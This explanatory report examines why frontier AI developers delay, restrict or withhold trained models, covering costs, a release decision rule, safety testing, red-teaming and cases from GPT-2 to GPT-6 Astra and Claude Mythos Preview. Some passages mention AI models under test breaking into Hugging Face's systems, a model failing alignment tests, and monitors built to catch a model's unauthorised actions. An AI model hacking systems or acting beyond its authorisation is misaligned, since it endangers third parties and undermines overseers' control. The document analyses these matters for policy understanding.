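# Why frontier AI developers delay or never release trained models

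## What it means to hold a trained model back

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and most of them earn money by selling access through a chat app or a programming interface on which other firms build products. Usually a developer trains a model, tests it and puts it on sale. But some finished models reach customers months late, some go only to a few chosen organisations, and some never leave the company that built them.

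Holding back a trained model seems odd at first, because training is expensive and developers recover the money only when the model is used. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. By July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Such runs are only a small part of what developers spend. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research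 and models that were never released.

Developers also pay serving costs, the cost of running a trained model to answer requests. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company's revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company with bills that large has a strong reason to sell the models it trains, so a decision to hold one back needs explaining.

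### From pretraining to open weights

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the text. The standard metric is pretraining loss, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Post-training then turns the raw model into a product. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good answers, and Kaplan lists among its results the ability to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest assistant.

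The developer can then widen access by degrees. The narrowest form is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development because an internally deployed model is already doing useful work, such as writing the company's code. Restricted release gives access to selected, vetted organisations, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. General availability lets any user, paying or free, use the model through an app or a programming interface. The widest form is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's learned numbers for anyone to download and, unlike with an app it can shut down, cannot take the copies back.

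Developers normally keep a new model to themselves for some time before releasing it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in-house before launch while their developers tested and refined them. So a gap between training and release does not by itself show that the developer decided to hold the model back.

It is also hard to say when the gap begins. A developer may finish pretraining in March, complete a first round of post-training in May, find a fault, retrain, and in September launch a model that differs a good deal from the one its staff used in the spring. Several products can also come from one pretrained base. Denain and Wu think it likely that the private models OpenAI and two Chinese companies sold to particular customers were lightly retrained versions of models already on public sale. Versions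 used inside the company are even harder to tell apart. Kwon and Casper point out that a product needs stable versions because customers depend on them, whereas staff can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other tools with no launch date to mark a version as done. A developer said to have had a model for six months may therefore have had only the base for that long, not the model it released.

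### The ways of holding back

In this report, holding a model back covers five outcomes. A delayed model eventually becomes generally available, but later than it was ready to be. A restricted release may lead to general availability or go no further. A developer can also release a model with some of its abilities blocked, use it only in-house, or abandon it, neither selling nor using it.

Release with abilities blocked is the easiest form of holding back to overlook, since the model is on sale and the announcement looks like any other. The developer withholds some of the model's abilities with safeguards, which are measures that block or detect harmful use. A common one is the misuse classifier, a separate system that checks requests or answers and flags those that look harmful. Safeguards also affect innocent users. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, it warned that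 they might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic, releasing new models at the same time, promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, so developers evidently loosen their blocking as well as tighten it.

A developer's own staff often work with models that lack the public version's safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which developers use for research. The same pretrained weights can therefore underlie both an unrestricted model for employees and a guarded one for the public.

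The forum essay *Model access for third-parties*, written in mid-2026, lists five things that can leave outside safety researchers with less access than a developer's own staff: models that are never released, models that are released late, safeguards, high prices or usage limits, and the lack of tools for retraining the model on their own tasks. A developer can put a model on general sale at a price almost nobody will pay, which has nearly the same effect as a restricted release, even though the developer hasn't vetted the users.

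Until a model is released, the situation looks the same to outsiders whether the developer plans to release it later, keep it for its own researchers or drop it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition, and AI Frontiers noted that the public would not get it for months.

All five outcomes concern a model that exists. Delaying the training of a model is a separate act, but news coverage regularly confuses the two. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, had paused model launches, and would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier-advancing model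 in research to improve later ones. Only the pause in launches, reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), keeps trained models from customers. The summary accompanying *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly described the six-week training delay as a delayed release. An earlier training pause could be confused with a delayed release in the same way. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents.

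The effect of a delay depends on what is delayed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) modelled the six-week pretraining delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. The 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. Both estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is somewhat low. A pause in launches might slow research even less, since staff could keep using the unreleased model.

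### A rule for the decision

A simple rule helps to keep the possible reasons apart. Release the model now if

R + B > C + H + A + W

where R is the revenue the developer expects and B the other benefits of release, such as reputation, lessons from users or good done in the world. On the other side, C is serving cost, H is expected harm (the chance of something going wrong multiplied by how bad it would be), and A is the advantage lost when rivals and their engineers can use the model too. W is the value of waiting: what the developer could expect to net if it held on to the model and chose again later. W cannot fall below zero, because never releasing the model is always open and nets nothing.

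The rule leaves out the cost of training because that money is gone whether or not the model goes on sale. A billion-dollar training bill is therefore no reason in itself to release a model, but the developer still has to pay for the next one. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asked how AI companies could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. One reply was that they could sell ever better small models and keep the largest for internal use. They could do this through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Meta used its unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth this way. The essay's author added that private demonstrations might satisfy investors, or that a government might pay.

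To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a model has one year of commercial life, and releasing it today would bring in $900 million of revenue and $100 million of other benefits. Serving it costs $400 million. There is a 1% chance of an incident that would do $10 billion of damage, so expected harm is $100 million, and lost advantage comes to another $100 million. If the developer waits three months instead, it loses a quarter of the sales but has time to build better safeguards, which cut the chance of an incident to 0.5%. W is then nine months of benefits ($750 million) minus serving cost ($300 million), expected harm ($50 million) and lost advantage ($75 million), or $325 million.

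| $ million | R + B | C | H | A | W | C + H + A + W | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 325 | 925 | Release |
| Testers find a 3% chance of an incident | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 325 | 1,125 | Wait |
| Model costs more to run until new chips arrive | 1,000 | 700 | 100 | 100 | 325 | 1,225 | Wait |

In the second row, testers discover that the model is better at breaking into computers than anyone had thought, and expected harm triples. We assume the new safeguards would still reduce the chance of harm to 0.5%. Releasing the model today would still leave the developer $200 million better off, but it waits because waiting is worth more. In the third row, the model is no more dangerous than at the start. The developer waits only because the model is expensive to run, and chips due in three months will bring the cost back down. Customers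 see the same three-month delay in both cases.

The harm term depends on whose harm the developer counts. A company that considered only its shareholders would count its own likely losses from lawsuits and lost customers, which may be far smaller than the damage to strangers. Some developers have a legal duty to consider other people too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty doesn't specify how much weight to give each of these, so two honest boards could apply it to the same model and decide differently.

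The rule also explains why developers use the intermediate forms. A restricted release loses most of R but also avoids most of H. In-house use earns nothing directly but preserves A. Releasing open weights cuts the developer's serving cost to nearly zero, because other people run the model on their own machines, but it can't be undone, so it is worth waiting longer before doing it.

### Evidence about motives

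Nobody outside a company sees the numbers it uses in such a calculation, if it uses any, so we have to rely on evidence of quite uneven quality to find out why it held a model back.

The best evidence is a decision that the developer recorded in its own document at the time. This may be a system card (the report it publishes on a model's abilities, tests and risks), a decision under its safety framework (the policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required protections), or a signed statement such as Amodei's essay. In such a record, the developer gives its reason before anyone knows the outcome, and later events can contradict it. But it is still the company's account of itself, written for particular readers. After a close reading of the October 2026 share-offering document, which was written for investors, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make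 real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later, Amodei wrote that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

An executive's later statement is weaker evidence, because the speaker knows the outcome and has had time to revise the story. One example is Amodei's account to the Council on Foreign Relations of how Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022.

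Reporting from unnamed staff is weaker evidence than that. It can reveal reasons a company would rather keep quiet, but readers cannot judge how much the source saw or what the source wanted. An outside analyst's inference from incentives is the weakest evidence. AI Frontiers argues that a company whose model can do the work of engineers and researchers has a powerful motive to keep it from competitors, and points to an internal-only coding assistant at Google. The motive is plausible, but the example does little to show that Google acted on it, since Google trained the assistant on its own proprietary data, which would be a good reason to keep it internal anyway.

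Companies are more willing to say that a model was too dangerous to sell than that it was disappointing or too expensive to run. Flattering reasons therefore tend to be well documented, while evidence for unflattering ones tends to come from leaks and inference. This makes a lack of evidence for a reason only a weak sign that the reason is rare.

A decision to hold a model back can be sincere and also please investors and answer critics. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause, at a time when AI safety advocates were increasingly criticising the company. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have switched its computers to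 post-training anyway. Another replied that such a public claim, if false, would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Neither had evidence about the training schedule.

The change that comes just before a release is often better evidence of why a model was held back than anything the developer said beforehand. If a model ships as soon as a new misuse classifier is ready, fear of misuse was probably the reason for the delay. A launch that follows a delivery of cheaper hardware suggests that the reason was serving cost. If the developer releases within days of a rival's launch, with no new protections, then competition mattered more than its earlier statements suggested. This evidence is strongest when the developer names the condition in advance. Amodei did so for the training delay, which Johnson quotes him as ready to extend if Anthropic was "not satisfied with our safety and security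 progress by January". The evidence is weakest when several things change in the same month, or when the model that ships has been retrained. It can also miss a real reason. If a model is both risky and too expensive to run, better safeguards alone will not get it released, and if cheaper hardware then arrives, an observer who looks only at the last change will attribute the delay to cost alone.

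## Time taken by safety testing and building safeguards

A developer has to test a model to estimate the harm it might do, and build effective safeguards to reduce that harm. How long this delays release depends mostly on what the tests find and how long the company's managers are willing to wait.

### From trained model to launch

Developers first find out what dangerous things the model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen or breaking into well-defended software. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff decide which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability, then begin with automated tests. If the results leave doubt, the company's safety advisers can ask for slower studies by experts, including laboratory trials. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get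 the model to do.

A model can finish its part of safety testing quickly. In one trial for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one on the official release. An attack on the core of an operating system took at most 12 hours.

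Making sure that a test measures the right thing can make testing take longer. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In one task, though, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

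Next, staff and hired testers try to make the model do what its safeguards should prevent, which is called red-teaming. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Four private firms attacked Astra, and OpenAI showed them which layer of protection had stopped each attempt so that they could target the weak points. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also used other models to attack Astra automatically. In one part of that exercise, generating Astra's answers took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. That would take a little over eight days on a thousand such chips, or less than a day on ten thousand.

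Outside evaluators check the developer's findings about dangerous abilities. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 problems in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology using versions saved before release, which let it start early, but those versions were not exactly what customers would get.

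When testers find a fault, the developer usually fixes it with further training, and the new version then needs testing too. Some safeguards also can't be built until the model exists. OpenAI uses detectors that read patterns in a model's internal activity. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the detectors again for each one.

| Step | What the developer can do early | What forces a wait |
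|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Test versions saved during training | An unclear or alarming score, which calls for expert study |
| Red-teaming | Try jailbreaks that worked on older models | A new jailbreak that works |
| Outside evaluation | Share a saved version | Evaluators' need for access and time |
| Repair by further training | Train against known faults | Retesting of each new version |
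| Safeguards | Design them and reuse old ones | Tuning them to the finished model |
| Decision | Draft the reports | Final results |

The tests can run side by side, so the slowest one sets the pace:

total wait = longest test + (repair + retest) for each fault that needs one + decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts ability tests, red-teaming and outside evaluation at the same time, that these take 5, 14 and 21 days, and that the release decision takes 2 more. If all goes well, the developer waits 23 days. If the red-teamers find a serious jailbreak, and the developer waits for all the results before spending a week on retraining and another 14 days on new attacks, the fix adds 21 days and the wait grows to 44. Faster ability tests would not shorten the wait in either case, because outside evaluation takes longer.

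At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it scored badly in alignment tests.

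### How a test result becomes a delay

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to further protections. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It ties both to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

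In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if it can find flaws of every severity that are unknown to the software's maker and exploit them (zero-day exploits) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level instruction.

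Under the framework, OpenAI may continue developing a High model with security controls to protect it, but must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to sell it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, it has committed to "halt further development".

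Suppose a model is ready on 1 June and scores above the High mark in cybersecurity for the first time. If suitable safeguards already exist, OpenAI can release it once the advisers have reviewed them. If the safeguards won't be ready until 15 July, the release is delayed by six weeks. OpenAI can shorten the wait by starting work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, as its framework directs. Long waits should therefore be most common the first time a model reaches a given level. When OpenAI launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026, it treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology and used the safeguards it had already built for the GPT-5.6 models.

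A threshold is meant to take revenue out of the decision rule described earlier. If the safeguards fall short, the developer waits, however much money the launch would bring in. But it is hard to decide what falls short. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the High standard very vague and found it unclear how much assurance would be enough. The chief executive may also accept whatever risk remains. Two careful companies could read the same results and wait for quite different lengths of time, or one company could become less patient over the years without changing its written policy.

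These commitments were voluntary at first. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### GPT-4

The best-known long wait, for GPT-4, came before any of these thresholds existed. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It described its work during those months in the model's technical report and system card, and said the safety work took six months.

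OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in the month that training ended. More than 50 people from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security eventually took part. OpenAI used their findings in further training, for instance by collecting new examples to teach the model to refuse requests for help in making dangerous chemicals. It also used GPT-4 as a grader to reward the model during training for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On OpenAI's own tests, the finished version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

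The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. The center could not retest the version OpenAI released because it had no access to that version, which could handle longer texts and was better in other ways that mattered for such tasks.

OpenAI also used the seven months to turn a raw model into a product. Much of the training served both safety and product development, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell. Some of the public had access to the model before its official launch. Microsoft confirmed on launch day that its Bing chatbot, which it had opened to a first group of users in February, was running on GPT-4. The evidence supports a delay of several months in which safety testing was a large part of the work,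 but it doesn't show how much sooner OpenAI would have launched without that testing.

### A release that cannot be undone

OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 twice in the summer of 2025, apparently for different reasons. *OpenAI Delays Release of Its Open AI Model* (Shapiro, 2025) reports that when chief executive Sam Altman announced the first delay in June, he called the model "unexpected and quite amazing", which sounds more like a research result than a safety problem. In July, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again without setting a new date. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because weights, once out, "can't be pulled back".

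A developer that hosts its model can block a jailbreak that users find, or ban the people using it. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Those people can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and run it unmonitored.

Extra testing can prevent far more damage when a developer releases a model's weights than when it hosts the model itself, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would do $10 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the flaw after two months, the expected damage is 10% of $20 million, or $2 million. If the weights are released and flawed copies stay in use for three years, it is 10% of $360 million, or $36 million. An extra month of testing that halved the chance of a flaw would prevent $1 million of expected damage in the first case and $18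 million in the second. A developer could reasonably decide to spend the extra month only if it planned to release the weights.

Models whose weights will be published also need different tests, because attackers will be able to retrain them. When OpenAI plans such a release, its framework calls for testers to try retraining the model themselves. The company released its open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025. It reported that its researchers had retrained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and that even these had not reached the framework's High threshold. Altman had said this sort of work still needed to be done, which makes the stated reason for the second delay more believable.

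Safety may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's July delay. Hours before Altman announced it, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a powerful open model, and OpenAI had hoped to offer the best one available. Aidan Clark, who led OpenAI's project, said the team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis", which covers more than safety.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI publicly applied the Critical level for the first time. It was already behind schedule. In July, models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in response. The pause also delayed Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

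On the night of 6 August, after several days of strong results in coding and hacking tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and began monitoring its actions wherever staff used it as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

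OpenAI did not follow its framework quite to the letter. Under the framework, it was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified matching safeguards, though it had also written there that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. The revision was still a plan on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company could fairly answer that it had not yet confirmed that a model had reached the Critical level, and that by writing new controls it was specifying the missing safeguards. Someone who had read "halt further development" literally might still have expected a fuller stop.

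OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison favours Astra because testers had designed many of the attempts to beat older models. OpenAI also added a monitor for customers who use Astra as an agent, which looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself and can stop a task. OpenAI had first built this system for its own staff's use of Astra.

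OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add vetted defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Forlini reported that the first group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

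According to the system card, Astra with the standard safeguards on completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample attack proving that a flaw is real, a routine part of defensive work. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Most customers therefore got a far weaker model for this kind of work than the one OpenAI had tested.

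An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face break-in and then because the company took extra time over safety. OpenAI had announced no launch date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. Astra launched 27 days after the finding of 7 August, so the finding can have delayed it by no more than that, and some of those days would have gone on ordinary testing anyway. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model in training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it.

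Most of Astra's delay came before its training ended, as would happen under a threshold that governs development. The usual measure, the time from the end of training to launch, misses that delay. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reported Altman's announcement that Astra's training was complete on 1 September. Astra launched two days later, while GPT-4 waited seven months. As developers test models earlier and apply safeguards during training, the time from the end of training to launch will become a less reliable measure of how long safety work delayed a model.

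The evidence that safety work caused this delay is unusually good. OpenAI had published the threshold 16 months earlier, announced the finding before it knew the outcome, and launched after adding the protections it had promised. Other motives are harder to rule out for the publicity than for the delay. Forlini described sales of AI for cyberdefence as a main priority for OpenAI, and a company in that business gains something by announcing that its model is dangerously good at hacking. The outside evidence for the Critical label was also more mixed than OpenAI's own. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but never against a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest problems. OpenAI applied the stricter label anyway, even though this hindered its launch, which is some evidence that it was sincere.

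### Shorter tests and rivals' releases

Safety testing does not necessarily take longer as models become more capable, because developers decide how much time to allow for it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

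When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to the new version of its Preparedness Framework, published four days after the story appeared. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company argued that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower studies to check those tests. This answer is partly reasonable, because an update to a model that has already had months of testing doesn't need all of it repeated, and a computer can run in a day what might take a team of people weeks. But it doesn't address the complaint, made by people who were doing the tests, that testing had become less thorough.

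The reports rest on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances, but there were eight of them, and OpenAI did not dispute the shorter times in its response. The reports suggest that competition can shorten testing, and that a developer decides how long to test much as it decides how much to spend. If a company can complete its standard tests in days but keeps a model in-house for six months, the delay probably has another cause, such as an unfinished safeguard or something unrelated to safety.

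Under its framework, OpenAI may also lower its requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the harm that one more release would add to what is already possible. If hackers can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, holding back a similar one prevents less harm. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards would create a 3% chance of disaster if no similar model were available. If a rival's model has already raised the chance to 2.5%, and the two together would raise it to 3%, the second release adds only half a percentage point.

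Each developer in turn could use this reasoning to relax its safeguards, so OpenAI attached conditions meant to prevent that. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. This last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the practice of whichever developer is least careful, so OpenAI could meet it and still not be very safe.

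OpenAI announced no such change for Astra. Its launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), described stronger protections than those on its previous model. Anthropic, by contrast, had withdrawn a related promise in February 2026, which was to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It argued that stopping while others continued could leave the world less safe.

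## Fear that outsiders would misuse the model

Safety tests may show that a model has a dangerous skill, but the developer often can't remove the skill without making the model less useful to legitimate customers. For example, a security engineer looking for holes in a bank's software needs much the same help as a thief who wants to rob the bank. Security experts call such a skill dual-use.

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its makers never intended, such as reveal a password. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. To fix a vulnerability, a defender has to find it, confirm that it is real (often by writing a small exploit), write a correction, called a patch, and get users to install it. An attacker only has to find the vulnerability and write an exploit, so a model that is good at those two steps helps both attackers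 and defenders.

Developers can produce a model with this ability without aiming for it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos Preview model to hack. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Biology raises the same problem. Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5, on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that drug developers use to deliver gene therapies. Someone else could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus.

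### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can respond by letting defenders use the model before anyone else. Carlini and colleagues argued for this by comparing AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as some people had feared, but they are now a basic tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to follow the same course, with defenders eventually using them to remove flaws before software ships. Until then, attackers could gain more than defenders if developers release such models carelessly.

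The argument depends on defenders repairing software faster than the ability spreads. Roughly, when attackers get a comparable model,

flaws still open = flaws found − (repairs per month × months of head start)

Suppose the model can find 5,000 serious flaws in widely used software and programmers can repair 500 a month (both numbers are invented). A six-month head start would leave 2,000 flaws unrepaired. If a rival released a similar model after three months, 3,500 would remain. Finding the flaws faster wouldn't help in either case, because programmers couldn't repair them any faster. Even a head start too short to repair every flaw is better than none, provided nobody steals the model or the list of unrepaired flaws during it.

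Publishing a software patch can also help attackers for a while, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the patch a roadmap to the bug, which attackers can exploit on any machine that hasn't been patched yet. A count of published patches therefore overstates how safe defenders are.

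### GPT-2 and staged release

The first prominent case was much milder. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of coherent English. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth that size. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

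OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. It published the weights each time, so it could not undo a release, but it could look for misuse of a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. VentureBeat quoted a paper in which OpenAI gave this as its reason for staggering the releases. Before the May release, the company also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon other groups would publish something similar.

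OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, also tried to replicate it, using computing time from a Google research programme. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish his full-size model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan as deliberate defiance. The date passed without a release, since OpenAI wrote in August that nobody had yet published a model of that size.

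Later that month a team at Brown University copied GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had built the copy by adapting another group's code, at a computing cost of about $50,000. On most test texts, its predictions were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's model. The team argued that OpenAI's delay could protect people only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that defenders needed large language models to detect text generated by other models.

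When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above 6.72 for the August version, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. But OpenAI also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

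This does not settle whether the nine-month wait was necessary. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected more misuse once such models wrote more coherently. People may also have misused it without OpenAI noticing. The delay did not stop the ability from spreading, because a copy was public about six months after the announcement. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the delay mainly as a precedent, telling MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work.

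### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to make it generally available. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes three hacking tests that Anthropic ran, each closer to a real attack than the one before.

Cybench is a public set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of them, ten times each, and it solved every one every time. A test can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, so Anthropic relied more on tests with real software. One of these, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks. In each, the model gets a rough description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to find and trigger it. With one try at each task, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus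 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

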